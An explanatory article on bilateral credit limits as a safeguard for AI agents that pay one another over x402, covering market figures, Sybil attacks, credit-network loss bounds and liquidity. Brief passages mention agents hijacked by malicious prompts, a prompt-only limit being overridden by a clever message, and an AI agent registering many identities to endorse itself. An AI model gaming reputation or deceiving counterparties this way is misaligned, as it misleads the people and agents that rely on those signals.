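# Bilateral credit limits as a safeguard in economies of AI agents

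## AI agents that pay each other, and what a credit limit does

A bilateral credit limit is the most that one party will let a particular counterparty owe it at any time. Banks set such limits on one another, and some researchers now propose similar limits for AI agents that buy services from each other over the internet. The limits are meant to cap what a dishonest or faulty agent can take.

An AI agent here means a software system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and pays counterparties without human approval of each deal. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how such a system works in a loop: the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model uses the result to plan the next one. Some agents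 deal only with others inside one organisation, or with partners who have agreed on common rules. Others operate in what Reid and colleagues call open environments, with no central authority and counterparties that may be completely unknown. Credit limits matter most there, because nobody has vetted the other side.

### How an agent pays

The most widely used protocol for agent payments is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A foundation with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe, has governed it since July 2026 (Linux Foundation, 2026). It is named after HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", which the engineers of the early web reserved for online payments that never caught on.

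Suppose an agent needs a weather forecast that a server sells for one cent. The agent requests the forecast, and the server returns code 402 with the price, the address to pay and the forms of payment it accepts. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer one cent and sends the request again with it attached. The server forwards the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that checks and processes such payments. Once the facilitator confirms that the authorisation is valid, the server produces the forecast and tells the facilitator to settle. The facilitator records the transfer on a blockchain, pays the network's fee and reports back to the server, which only then sends the forecast. Coinbase's *How it works* describes this process in nine steps, with the buyer signing at step three and receiving the goods at step nine.

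Agents usually pay in USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token pegged to the dollar). Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that a developer loads the agent's wallet with USDC, and the agent spends it on fresh data, help from a more capable model or a tool that checks code for security flaws. On Base, the blockchain that carries most of the traffic, more than 87% of payments were for less than 10 cents. For payments that small, the card fee can exceed the price of the service. Circle, which issues USDC, collects signed authorisations and settles the net amounts in bulk, so one network fee covers many purchases.

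### How large the market is

By mid-2025, x402 had carried only about 1,500 payments on Base. Little more than a year later, the total had passed 138 million, according to figures that Grigera Naón reports. The dollar totals are much smaller, and published figures disagree because analysts covered different dates and blockchains and excluded different transactions. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, started from all the payments that known facilitators had settled. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, did much the same for Base alone. The totals in Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* exclude tests and wash trades, in which one party trades with itself to appear more active. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, a paper from Circle's research group, removed payments from a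 wallet to itself.

| Count | Period | Blockchains | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | Base, Solana, Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Visa | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | Mostly Base, Solana, Polygon | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Ramji and colleagues | 23 March to 26 August 2026 | 16 blockchains | 66.1 million | $6.1 million |

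The number of payments counted depends heavily on the starting date. Ling and colleagues found 137 million payments, 107 million of them in November and December 2025, while Ramji and colleagues began counting after the peak. On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator began to charge a fee per payment, and traffic collapsed. Several big operators also wound down that month, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of the fee. From January to June, Base carried about 145,500 payments a day.

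Much of the peak was not trade. Ling and colleagues traced the payments and found that in 21% of them, which held 54% of the value, a wallet provably paid itself or the money circled inside a closed group of wallets. Another 64% of payments stayed inside clusters of linked wallets, most of which had a common source of funds. The remaining 15% reached somebody outside any cluster they could identify.

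Even identifying x402 payments takes judgement. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that these payments look like any other authorised USDC transfer on the blockchain, so a count based on blockchain records alone is an upper bound. Ling and colleagues counted only transfers relayed by a listed facilitator. Without this filter, their total would have been $772 million instead of $44 million.

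Two other figures don't match the table well. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) quotes an estimate by the trading firm Keyrock of $73 million across 176 million payments up to April 2026. It covers agents' blockchain payments in general, which may be why it is higher. The news site Genfinity (2026) reported in April that x402 had carried 75 million payments in the previous 30 days, and the exchange LCX gave the same 30-day figure in July. The counter behind both reports had probably stopped updating. At the rate that Ling and colleagues measured, Base would need about 17 months to carry 75 million payments.

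It is unclear how many of these buyers are AI agents, since an ordinary script leaves the same trace. Hodge screened out self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He judged that between 0.6% and 7.5% of this, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents. His test may be too strict, because it classes an agent as a script if it keeps paying one seller the same price. The best guide to x402 in mid-2026 is the count by Ramji and colleagues, who found about 420,000 payments a day, worth some $39,000 in total, with a median payment of one cent.

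### Paying a stranger

Anyone can list a service under any description without approval, and anyone can register an agent in ERC-8004, a public registry of agent identities and ratings. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 registered identities by October 2026. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* counts 1.68 million, of which only 12% have a readable description. Because an identity costs so little, one party can secretly control thousands of them, usually called Sybil identities.

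A long record of payments is also cheap to produce. In one cluster that Ling and colleagues traced, one funder supplied 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, and 98% of the money went back to the funder. The net cost was $6,917. A buyer who ranked sellers by number of payments would have ranked this recipient first. Ling and colleagues make no claim about intent, and the cluster may be a company's internal bookkeeping.

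The buyer pays before delivery, and no step in the x402 sequence lets it inspect the forecast or get its money back. If the forecast turns out to be invented, the buyer has little recourse. A one-cent loss is not worth a lawsuit, and for a larger sum the buyer may be unable to identify anyone to sue because, as Hodge notes, claims to own an agent's address are voluntary and unverified. Visa adds that existing law does not make clear who is responsible for an agent's bad purchase (the person who delegated the task, the platform, the company that built the model or the merchant), and that there is no settled method for reversing a payment that has passed through a chain of agents. The seller can also drop its identity and register another. *The economic web of trust*, an essay by the blockchain company IOG, points out that the new identity starts with no history, but this hurts the seller only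 if buyers insist on seeing one.

### IOUs and bilateral credit limits

An IOU is a promise to deliver value later, and it is worth nothing if its issuer defaults. An agent that accepts an IOU is therefore lending to the issuer. The agent's exposure to a counterparty is the amount it would lose if that counterparty defaulted now, and a bilateral credit limit caps that amount.

In a simple example with three agents, A writes market summaries, B cleans data and C sells price feeds. B has worked with A before and will let A owe it up to $8. C has worked with B and will let B owe it up to $10. C has never dealt with A and gives it no credit.

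A wants to buy a $5 price feed from C, but C would refuse A's IOU, so A pays through B. A issues a $5 IOU to B, B issues a $5 IOU to C, and C provides the feed. B now owes $5 and is owed $5, so it is no richer or poorer. Later, C buys a $2 summary from A. No new IOUs are needed, because C cancels $2 of B's debt to it and B cancels $2 of A's debt to it. Each credit limit regains $2 of room.

| | A owes B | Room left under B's $8 limit | B owes C | Room left under C's $10 limit | Net position of A, B, C |
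|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $0 | $8 | $0 | $10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| After A pays C $5 | $5 | $3 | $5 | $5 | −5, 0, +5 |
| After C pays A $2 | $3 | $5 | $3 | $7 | −3, 0, +3 |

A further $3 from C to A would clear both debts and restore both limits. After that, C could pay A on credit only if B had set a limit for C and A had set one for B.

Suppose instead that A disappears right after the first payment. B loses $5 and still owes C $5. C, which never extended credit to A, loses nothing unless B fails too. A could have cost B at most $8, and opening a thousand new accounts would not have raised that maximum, because B has extended no credit to any of them. The formal model of credit networks extends this bound to networks of any size. The bound does depend on B being selective about credit. If B automatically gave every newcomer an $8 credit limit, a thousand accounts could take $8,000.

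With x402 the buyer bears the risk instead, because it pays before the seller delivers the forecast. The buyer can set a credit limit too, by counting the money it has paid for unchecked work as the seller's debt and no longer buying when that debt reaches, say, 50 cents. Zhang and colleagues designed AgentValve, a payment protocol for agents, to limit this risk. Each link in the protocol has a trust capacity, which authorises payments up to a set amount without putting anyone in debt.

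### Spending caps and group debt limits

Developers already use another kind of limit, a spending cap, which a principal sets on its own agent by putting a fixed amount in the agent's wallet. A developer who loads $20 can lose no more than $20 through that agent, but one dishonest seller may take all of it. The cap also doesn't protect anyone who lends to the agent.

Group debt limits are a feature of mutual credit, a system in which buyers create money by going into debt and destroy it by repaying. In Sardex, a mutual credit network of firms in Sardinia, each firm starts at zero and may run a negative balance up to a limit that reflects what it can offer the other members. Sardex knows who its members are and has occasionally had to sue one to recover a debt, which a group of anonymous agents couldn't do. If such a group gave every new account a $100 limit, one party with a hundred accounts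 could leave owing $10,000, and members who had never dealt with that party could end up sharing the loss.

Under a bilateral limit, the agent that decides how much credit to extend also bears the loss if the other agent doesn't repay. B chose to risk $8 on A, so B can lose that $8.

### Bounding the loss instead of predicting behaviour

A reputation score summarises past feedback or behaviour, and counterparties use it to decide whom to deal with. It can help a buyer avoid a seller with a bad record, but, as Zhang and colleagues argue, it does not limit how much the buyer loses when the score is wrong. A stake is money that an agent deposits in advance and forfeits if a judge or voters find that it misbehaved. It deters cheating and may compensate the victim, but it ties up capital and requires someone to judge the agent's behaviour.

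Credit limits are meant to protect lenders when an unknown agent's behavior is hard to predict. A new agent has no record, and an older agent's record may be fake. Even a genuine record can mislead, because an agent may behave well until a large payment comes along, and its principal can replace the software behind an established identity overnight. A limit caps the lender's loss at the same amount whether the agent is a fraud, has malfunctioned or has been hijacked with a malicious prompt, and the lender doesn't need to find out which. IOG similarly describes a loan as a bounded wager on the borrower, and concedes that a patient attacker can still build up a good history, attract real money and default.

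Setting a credit limit also requires a forecast, but the loss from a bad one is known in advance. If B is quite wrong about A, B loses $8. Limits do not keep small losses from adding up, though. If 10,000 buyers each risk 50 cents on the same seller, the seller can take $5,000, however careful each buyer was.

Credit limits also block honest trade. After the first payment in the example, A has $3 of room left with B, so a $4 purchase through B fails even if A would have repaid the next day. An honest newcomer with no links cannot buy on credit at all. Larger payments are also refused more often. Zhang and colleagues simulated heavy traffic among 2,048 agents whose links had capacities between 10 and 100 units. When demand was spread evenly, the network carried every payment of 5 units but only 54% of payments of 80 units. When demand was concentrated on a few shared routes, it carried 74%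 of the 5-unit payments and under 5% of the 80-unit payments.

At the median x402 price of one cent, a $1 limit covers a hundred purchases, but a few buyers do most of the spending. Among 813 buyers whom Ramji and colleagues studied closely, the 79 largest accounted for 91% of the money. Limits that suit the typical buyer could block much of what those 79 want to buy.

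## The credit network model: why unlimited minting does not raise the loss

A could not raise B's maximum loss by opening more accounts, and a similar limit holds in credit networks of any size. A credit network is a graph in which every participant issues its own IOUs, each link carries a bilateral credit limit, and payments travel along chains of links. Researchers developed the model between 2005 and 2010, mostly for online marketplaces, where people were already trading with strangers who could open new accounts at almost no cost.

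### From insured sales to credit networks

*TrustDavis* (DeFigueiredo and Barr, 2005) proposes replacing praise with liability to protect buyers on auction sites such as eBay, where a group of accounts could praise one another and then cheat a customer. A participant who trusts somebody publishes a reference, which is an offer to cover the losses that person causes, up to a stated amount. If you give a seller a $100 reference and the seller ships nothing, you reimburse the buyer up to $100. You can charge a premium for taking this risk. A newcomer nobody knows can leave a deposit with a member, who then vouches for them.

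In the main example, a buyer wants $150 of goods from an unknown seller. The buyer's friend vouches for the seller up to $100 and for a colleague up to $50, and the colleague vouches for the seller up to $50. If the seller disappears with the money, the buyer collects $100 from the friend and $50 from the colleague. If the colleague refuses to pay, the friend owes that $50 too. The seller takes out similar cover against the buyer. The largest sale the buyer can insure is the maximum flow from buyer to seller, which is the most that can pass through the network without any link carrying more than its stated amount.

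In *Liquidity in Credit Networks* (2010), Dandekar, Goel and colleagues name three groups that arrived at the model independently: DeFigueiredo and Barr, Ghosh and colleagues (2007), and Karlan and colleagues (2009). Ghosh and colleagues used it to limit what bidders could pay in an auction, while Karlan and colleagues treated social ties as a kind of collateral. Dandekar and colleagues then turned it into a general payment system. In their version, every participant prints its own currency and a payee accepts any currency whose issuer it trusts, so the network needs no common money.

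### How a payment changes the limits

Write limit(u, v) for the most that participant u will let participant v owe it. Write debt(v, u) for what v owes u after the two have cancelled any debts in the opposite direction, so that at most one of them owes the other. The room that v has left for paying u is then

room(u, v) = limit(u, v) − debt(v, u) + debt(u, v).

The last term is there because u will always accept its own IOUs as payment. If u owes v $5, v can pay u $5 by cancelling that debt, even if u gives v no credit.

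To pay an amount p along a chain, each participant issues an IOU for p to the next one, or cancels an IOU that it holds from the next one. On every link, the payment lowers the room in one direction by p and raises it by p in the other. In the earlier example, A's $5 payment through B cut room(B, A) from $8 to $3 and raised room(A, B) from zero to $5, so the two still add up to $8. Trade therefore moves credit around the network without changing the total.

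A payer can also split a payment over several chains. The payment goes through if the maximum flow of credit from the payee to the payer is at least p.

### The bound and its proof

Divide the participants into the honest ones and the dishonest ones, and count every Sybil identity among the dishonest. The links that lead from honest participants to dishonest ones form the cut. Now suppose that all the dishonest participants default at the same moment. The theorem has three parts:

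- The honest participants together lose at most the sum of the limits on the cut.
- Each honest participant loses at most the sum of the limits that it extended directly to dishonest participants.
- An honest participant that extended them nothing loses nothing.

To prove it, take any honest participant h and any dishonest participant a. Before h accepts an IOU from a, it checks that the new total will not exceed limit(h, a). So debt(a, h) ≤ limit(h, a) at all times, however many payments have passed between them. (If h later lowers the limit, the old figure applies until a has paid the debt down.) When the dishonest participants default, h loses the IOUs that it holds from them. It loses nothing else, because its remaining claims are on honest participants, who pay in full. Hence

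loss of h = Σ debt(a, h) ≤ Σ limit(h, a),

where both sums run over all dishonest participants a. This proves the second part of the theorem. If h set all of those limits to zero, its loss is zero, which is the third part. Adding up the inequality over all honest participants gives the first.

The sum does not include the limits that dishonest participants set for one another or the IOUs they issue among themselves, so they can raise both as far as they like without changing the result. Dandekar and colleagues make the same argument in words and call the system fair because it protects each participant from the poor judgement of others.

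The cut also limits what the attackers can buy from sellers who do not know them. A payment from an attacker to a distant honest seller has to cross the cut, where an honest participant accepts the attacker's IOU and issues its own, so the seller ends up holding an honest participant's IOU. Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the trust capacities in AgentValve.

### Ten thousand Sybil identities

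An honest agent D now joins the agents of the earlier example. B lets A owe it up to $8, and D lets A owe it up to $4. C gives A no credit, but it lets B owe it up to $10 and D up to $6. B and D give each other no credit. If A buys as much as it can from C and then disappears, B loses $8 and D loses $4.

Now A creates 10,000 Sybil identities before it attacks. Each gives A and every other Sybil a credit limit of $1 million. Each then mints $1 million in IOUs and hands them to A, which holds claims worth $10 billion on paper. One of the Sybils orders $1,000 of price feeds from C. The Sybil can pass $1,000 to A, but A can pass on only $8 to B and $4 to D before both refuse any more of its IOUs. C delivers $12 of price feeds and receives $8 of B's IOUs and $4 of D's in return. When A and its Sybils vanish, the losses are the same as before.

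Suppose instead that all accounts share one currency and each can mint it. B, C and D each hold 100 tokens, each token buys $1 of goods, and prices rise in proportion to the number of tokens. If A mints 100 tokens for itself, the supply grows from 300 to 400 and everyone's savings buy a quarter less. In general, when m tokens are added to an existing M, every holder loses a share m/(M + m) of the value of their tokens. If A mints 10 billion tokens, the others' 300 tokens will together buy less than a thousandth of a cent of goods.

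| | Limit for A | Loss if A acts alone | Loss with 10,000 Sybils | Loss in a shared currency after the same minting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | $8 | $8 | $8 | almost $100 |
| C | $0 | $0 | $0 | almost $100 |
| D | $4 | $4 | $4 | almost $100 |
| Total | $12 | $12 | $12 | almost $300 |

C suffers as much as B in the shared currency, although C never agreed to trust A. Most real currencies avoid this by letting only one issuer mint, such as Circle for USDC, but everyone then depends on that issuer.

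Sybils also work against reputation systems that count endorsements. Reid and colleagues describe an AI agent that registers many identities to endorse itself instead of earning a real record. The system measures trust by the number of endorsers and can't detect that one agent controls them all. Reid and colleagues propose tying every identity to a verified principal. A credit network doesn't require knowing who is behind an identity, because a Sybil's endorsement of A carries no weight with B unless B has chosen to risk money on that Sybil.

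### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that honest participants keep their promises. Suppose B cannot absorb the $8 loss and stops paying its debts. B then belongs on the dishonest side of the cut, whatever its intentions, and the bound becomes $14, the sum of C's $10 limit for B and D's $4 limit for A. C can now lose up to $10 because of an attacker it never dealt with. A weaker guarantee still holds. *Credit Networks* (Goel, 2022), a lecture at Stanford, states as a general property of the model that a participant can lose money only when its direct neighbours default, and only up to the amount for which it trusts each of them. Defaults can still spread from neighbour to neighbour.

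Participants must also enforce their limits at all times. DeFigueiredo and Barr require anyone who has given a reference to check, in real time, that nobody else is already using it. If B ran ten servers and each compared A's debt with its own copy of the accounts, A could spend $8 at every server at once, and B's $8 limit would become an $80 limit. A limit that exists only as an instruction in a language model's prompt is even weaker, since a clever message might cause the model to ignore it.

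The theorem also assumes, less obviously, that honest participants get what they pay for. Suppose C pays A $50 in IOUs for a market summary that turns out to be worthless. A can accept the IOUs because it sets its own limit for C as high as it wants. C honors them, A spends the $50 on real goods, and C has lost $50 even though its limit for A was zero. The theorem doesn't cover this loss because it counts only unpaid IOUs from dishonest participants. As with x402, C can make its limit apply to the loss by counting prepayments as A's debt. With a zero limit, C would then refuse to pay A in advance unless somebody it trusted insured the purchase, as in TrustDavis.

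Finally, the protection depends on participants not extending new credit carelessly. B could undo it by giving credit to every newcomer, or by opening a new $8 line for A's next identity each time the previous one defaulted. Over time, the most that honest participants can lose is the sum of all the credit lines they ever opened to the attackers, including the replacements.

### Behaving well and then defaulting

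A patient attacker can get around a small limit by earning a larger one. Suppose B raises A's limit by a quarter every time A borrows up to the limit and repays in full. Starting from $8, twenty such rounds bring the limit to $694. A then borrows $694 and disappears. B's loss is still within the theorem's bound, but A has in effect chosen the size of that bound. A 1% fee on every earlier loan would have earned B only about $27.

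The theorem takes the limits as given, so it doesn't protect against this attack. Protection has to come from the rule B uses to raise them. DeFigueiredo and Barr proposed that a participant should extend additional credit to a trading partner only out of what it has gained by trading with that partner instead of taking its next best option. In their example, a buyer spends her $190 on three shirts from an unreliable seller, including $40 for insurance. She values the shirts at $300, and her best alternative would have left her with goods and cash worth $280, so she gains $20 by choosing this seller. She puts $5 of this into a fund for that seller and gives the seller references only up to the amount in the fund. After ten purchases like this one, she has gained $200 and risks $50. If the seller then cheats her out of the $50, she is still $150 better off than if they had never traded.

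Under this rule, B raises A's limit much more slowly than with the 25% increases. If the 1% fee is pure profit and B adds all of it to A's limit, twenty rounds lift the limit from $8 to $9.76. A default at that point costs B $9.76, of which $1.76 came from A. The net loss cannot exceed the original $8, however long A waits. Extra identities do not help A either, since each has to bring in real profit before B raises its limit.

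Growth this slow could also hold back honest trade. DeFigueiredo and Barr did not know whether the funds would grow fast enough to support the trade people wanted, and they left the question to future simulations. They also worried that the system could collapse if many insurers misjudged the risk of fraud and went bankrupt. An AI agent following the rule must also estimate what a purchase was worth and what its best alternative would have been, so an attacker that can inflate those estimates can increase its own credit.

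### Earning trust through intermediaries

B can see whether A repays a loan, but an intermediary in a sale can't see what the seller delivered, so it is harder for it to decide how to adjust its trust afterward. Suppose B raises A's limit whenever a customer reports a good purchase from A. If A secretly controls the customer, A can have it report any number of sales that never took place. The customer could also falsely claim that A never delivered and collect the insurance from B. DeFigueiredo and Barr dealt with false claims by having each intermediary limit its cover to the smaller of the amounts for which it trusts the buyer and the seller.

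*Sybilproof transitive trust protocols* (Resnick and Sami, 2009) studies how to update trust along a chain. In its model, each party keeps a trust account for every other party. Two parties can deal directly if the balance covers the possible loss from a bad deal, and otherwise they need a chain of intermediaries. A protocol adjusts the accounts after the deal. As Dandekar and colleagues summarise the paper's theorem, any protocol for updating credit that is Sybil-proof by Resnick and Sami's definition can reduce the network's total credit balances in expectation. So a network that lets its members deal through intermediaries, and gives attackers no reward for fake identities, may lose credit over time. This result applies to credit that changes with experience, and it does not weaken the loss bound for fixed limits.

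Resnick and Sami assume that the party taking the risk observes whether the deal went well. Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, study a harsher setting modelled on file-sharing networks. Agents do units of work for one another, nobody else can observe the work, and no agent trusts another until the other has done work for it. Agents report the work they have done and received, and may lie. A mechanism turns the reports into scores, and an agent with time to spare works for the highest-scoring agent that asks.

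Their main result is that four reasonable requirements together guarantee a disastrous Sybil attack:

- Adding an idle account changes nobody's score.
- Scores depend on the pattern of reported work and not on the agents' names.
- An agent can never raise its own score or lower a rival's with a false report.
- Once an agent has done enough work for you, you will also work for any number of newcomers who have done enough work for that agent. Seuken and Parkes call this strong transitive trust.

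In the proof, an attacker does a fixed amount of honest work for a victim, then creates n Sybils and reports that each of them has worked for the attacker. If n real newcomers had done that work, the victim would owe each of them a unit of work under the last requirement. Names do not matter, so the victim must treat the Sybils the same way. The work the attacker receives grows with n while its honest work stays fixed, so the ratio of the two has no upper limit.

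Seuken and Parkes illustrate the attack on Drop-Edge, a mechanism that ignores the reports of agents who are currently asking for work and calculates scores from maximum flows. The attacker and the victim have each done 10 units of work for the other, and the attacker reports three Sybils with 10 units each. Drop-Edge fails even though it uses the same kind of calculation as a credit network, because work done for one Sybil does not reduce the scores of the others, so the attacker can reuse the same trust for each new identity. In a credit network, every payment uses up some of the credit on the link it crosses, so three Sybils behind a $10 limit get $10 between them. Seuken and Parkes explain that credit networks are Sybil-proof because an agent that vouches for its own Sybil has to pay for whatever the Sybil consumes.

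Seuken and Parkes also found a partial remedy for mechanisms based on reports. If the last requirement covers only one newcomer instead of any number, a modified version of Drop-Edge stops the unlimited attack. The victim tracks the trust that each agent has earned directly, and reduces it whenever the victim works for somebody on that agent's recommendation. However, they proved that even with this weaker requirement, an attacker can still always get some work through a Sybil without lowering its own score, as long as the other three requirements hold. A mechanism can prevent this by deducting the work a Sybil receives from the score of the agent that recommended it, but then honest agents have a reason not to report the help they receive, because a truthful report can lower their own score.

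The work that an attacker must do to gain its initial trust matters in these results. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, found an error in Seuken and Parkes's 2011 impossibility theorem. The proof assumed that the attack required no work, although the attacker had to do real work for the victim before its reports counted. Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction. Stannat and colleagues restored the theorem by adding the condition that a new Sybil never lowers the scores of earlier ones, which has much the same effect as strong transitive trust.

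Open markets of AI agents are closer to the setting of Seuken and Parkes than to a circle of friends, because most agents start without a link to anyone. Credit networks are safer partly because they rely on somebody having already decided whom to trust and how far. Where such links are missing, a mechanism has to build trust from behaviour, and Stannat and colleagues found conditions under which it can do this without rewarding an unlimited number of Sybils. One condition is that all the newcomers who depend on the same agent's report must together receive no more than the score a single newcomer would have received. This disadvantages honest newcomers, because ten real agents introduced by the same partner get no more trust in total than one would have had alone.

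## The credit network model: how much trade the limits prevent

The limits that cap what an attacker can take also block some payments between honest participants. Each payment over a link reduces how much more can be sent in that direction and increases how much can be sent back by the same amount, so the link can keep carrying payments only if they flow both ways. If A buys from B every week and sells nothing, A eventually reaches B's limit and its next purchase fails, even if A intends to repay. A network's liquidity is the share of wanted payments that it can carry within its limits.

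### One link in numbers

Suppose B and C let each other owe up to $2, and at each step a coin toss decides which of them tries to pay the other $1. B can pay $2 before reaching its limit, so it starts with $2 of room. Each payment B makes lowers its room by $1 and each payment it receives raises it by $1, so the room ranges from $0, where B cannot pay, to $4, where C cannot. A move from one value to the next is as likely as the move back, so in the long run the room takes each of the five values a fifth of the time. It is therefore at $0 or $4 two-fifths of the time, and half the payments attempted then fail, so one payment in five fails overall.

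In general, if the two limits add up to c, which is the link's capacity, a share 1/(c + 1) of $1 payments fails.

| Limit in each direction | Capacity c | Payments that fail |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2 | 33% |
| $2 | $4 | 20% |
| $5 | $10 | 9.1% |
| $50 | $100 | 1.0% |

Only the sum of the two limits affects the long-run failure rate, so limits of $4 and $0 also give 20%. Larger payments fail more often. If B and C trade in amounts of $2, the room can only be $0, $2 or $4, and a third of payments fail. For payments of varying size, a formula derived in *Strategic Formation of Credit Networks* (Dandekar, Goel and colleagues, 2015) implies that the failure rate is roughly the average payment divided by c, as long as few payments exceed c.

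### Many links

In their 2010 paper, Dandekar and colleagues extended this analysis to whole networks. At each step, a payer and a payee are chosen at random, and $1 moves between them if some chain of links has room for it. Otherwise, the payment fails and nothing changes. Each link has capacity c and can be in c + 1 states, so a network of m links has (c + 1)^m states. The next state depends only on the present one and the random draw, so the process is a Markov chain. Even ten links of capacity 10 have about 26 billion states, too many to examine one by one.

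The problem is manageable because the choice of route does not matter. A participant's total room is the most it could pay to all its neighbours combined. A $1 payment lowers the payer's total room by $1 and raises the payee's by $1. An intermediary's total stays the same, because it loses $1 of room towards the next participant and gains $1 towards the previous one. Each participant's total room after the payment is therefore the same whichever route is used.

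The totals also determine which payments can go through. A link between two members of a group always adds c to the sum of the members' total room, whatever the link's state. Subtracting the capacity of these inside links from the sum therefore gives the amount that the group can pay to outsiders. A payment succeeds if every group that contains the payer but not the payee can pay out enough. The routes that payments take therefore don't affect which payments in a series succeed.

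States with the same totals can be treated as one class. If, for every pair u and v, u wants to pay v as often as v wants to pay u, then a move between two classes is as likely as the move back. The network then spends equal time in each class it can reach, as B's room did with its five values. A payment's failure rate is therefore the share of these classes in which it is blocked.

This argument holds only if routing is free. *A Mathematical Theory of Payment Channel Networks* (Pickhardt, 2026) studies Bitcoin's Lightning network, where pairs of users lock up money together to form links that behave like credit links. If intermediaries charge different fees in the two directions of a link, payers looking for the cheapest route gradually empty most links in one direction. Payments that are possible in principle then become less reliable.

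### Failure rates by shape

In any network with symmetric demand, a participant whose links have a combined capacity of d has no credit left to pay with at most 1/(d + 1) of the time. With ten links of capacity 10, that is at most about 1% of the time. A payment can still fail further along the chain, and how often depends on the shape of the network.

In a tree, which has no closed loops, there is only one route between any two participants, and the links behave independently. A payment over l links succeeds with probability (c/(c + 1))^l. With c = 10, this is 91% for one link, 83% for two, 62% for five and 39% for ten. On a line of 100 participants who all trade with one another, only 18% of payments succeed on average. (The paper says that success on a line of n participants falls in proportion to c/n², but its own formula gives c/n.)

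Denser networks have much lower failure rates. If all n participants are linked to one another, the failure rate falls in proportion to 1/(nc), so doubling either the number of participants or the limits roughly halves it. For random networks, Dandekar and colleagues conjectured a failure rate proportional to 1/(kc), where k is the average number of links per participant.

In *Connectivity in Random Forests and Credit Networks*, Goel, Khanna and colleagues later proved a guarantee for networks of any shape. It depends on the network's expansion h. Each group with at most half the participants has a ratio, the total capacity of the links leaving the group divided by its number of members, and h is the smallest of these ratios. On average over all pairs, at least a fraction 1 − 2/h of $1 payments succeed, so an expansion of 20 guarantees 90%. The guarantee also covers a well-connected community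 inside a sparse network. The proof relies on the fact that the chance that one participant can pay another equals the chance that a randomly chosen set of links without closed loops connects them.

These results assume that all payments are the same size. *Continuous Credit Networks and Layer 2 Blockchains* (2020) extends the model to payments of any size, which also makes it possible to efficiently sample typical states of a large network.

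### Simulations, and the price in exposure

Dandekar and colleagues also simulated random payments on two kinds of network. In one, links formed at random, and in the other, newcomers were more likely to link to participants who already had many links, as often happens in social networks. Each simulation ran until the success rate settled, and each result is an average over 100 networks.

With 200 participants, about 25 links each and a capacity of 1 per link, more than 90% of payments succeeded in both kinds of network. With 10 links each, about 78% succeeded when links were purely random and 75% in the other kind, and these rates hardly changed as the network grew from 20 to 500 participants. As the capacity c increased from 1 to 10 in networks of 100 participants, the success rate closely followed 1 − 2/(10c), which rises from 80% to 98%.

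Under this formula, reducing payment failures means accepting a larger maximum loss. A participant with 10 links of capacity c lets others owe it about 5c dollars in total, half of its links' combined capacity. At c = 1 it risks $5 and one payment in five fails, and at c = 10 it risks $50 and one in fifty fails. In a well-connected network with even demand, the failure rate for $1 payments is therefore about 1 divided by the number of dollars each participant puts at risk.

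### Comparison with a central currency

To see what a network gives up by having no common money, Dandekar and colleagues modelled a central currency as a star. A bank sits in the middle, and everybody accepts any amount of its money. A payment now fails only when the payer has no money left. If n participants share C dollars, and every way of dividing the dollars is equally likely, the chance that a given payer has none is

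(n − 1)/(C + n − 1).

For a fair comparison, each participant gets as much money as the others would have let it owe in the credit network, so C equals the combined capacity of all links. In the table below, the rates for the line, ring and star and all the rates for the central currency follow from the paper's formulas. The other rates come from the simulations.

| Network | Capacity per link | Failures in the credit network | Failures with a central currency |
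|---|---|---|---|
| Line of 100 | 10 | 82% | 9% |
| Ring of 100 | 10 | 80% | 9% |
| Star of 100 | 10 | 17% | 9% |
| Random, 10 links each | 1 | 22% | 17% |
| Newcomers prefer well-linked members, 10 links each | 1 | 25% | 17% |
| Random, 200 participants, 25 links each | 1 | under 10% | 7% |

When every agent is linked to every other, both failure rates shrink in proportion to 1/(nc). A dense credit network therefore loses fairly little trade compared with a central currency. A sparse network loses most of its trade, because payments pass through long chains with many links that can run out of credit. A new market of AI agents would probably start out sparse, since few agents have reason to trust each other.

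### When buyers and sellers are different parties

All of these rates assume symmetric demand. Trade can continue indefinitely under a weaker condition, that each participant earns as much as it spends over time. For example, C can keep buying from A, A from B and B from C, even though no two of them trade in both directions.

*High Throughput Cryptocurrency Routing in Payment Channel Networks* (Sivaraman, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) splits demand into a part that circulates in this way and a part that flows one way. A network with enough capacity can carry all of the circulating part, but it cannot sustain the one-way part at any capacity unless somebody refills the links from outside. If A spends $1 a day and earns nothing, a $10 limit lasts ten days and a $100 limit lasts a hundred.

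One-way buyers can also block other people's trade. Sivaraman, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Network Topology on Credit Network Throughput*, give an example in which A and C trade through B, with $10 limits in both directions on both links. In each round A can pay C $10 and C can pay A $10, which leaves every balance unchanged, so the network carries $20 a round. Then B buys $5 of services from each of them on credit and sells nothing. B now has only $5 of credit left with each, so A and C can exchange only $10 a round. After B buys another $5 from each, it has no credit left and can't pass on payments. Trade between A and C stops, although both are solvent, neither owes anything and no limit has changed.

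Within the network, A and C can undo this only if one of them starts buying from B. Checking in advance whether a network can get stuck this way is NP-hard, so a fast method that works for every network is unlikely to exist. But the 2021 paper offers a quick procedure that limits how many links could be affected.

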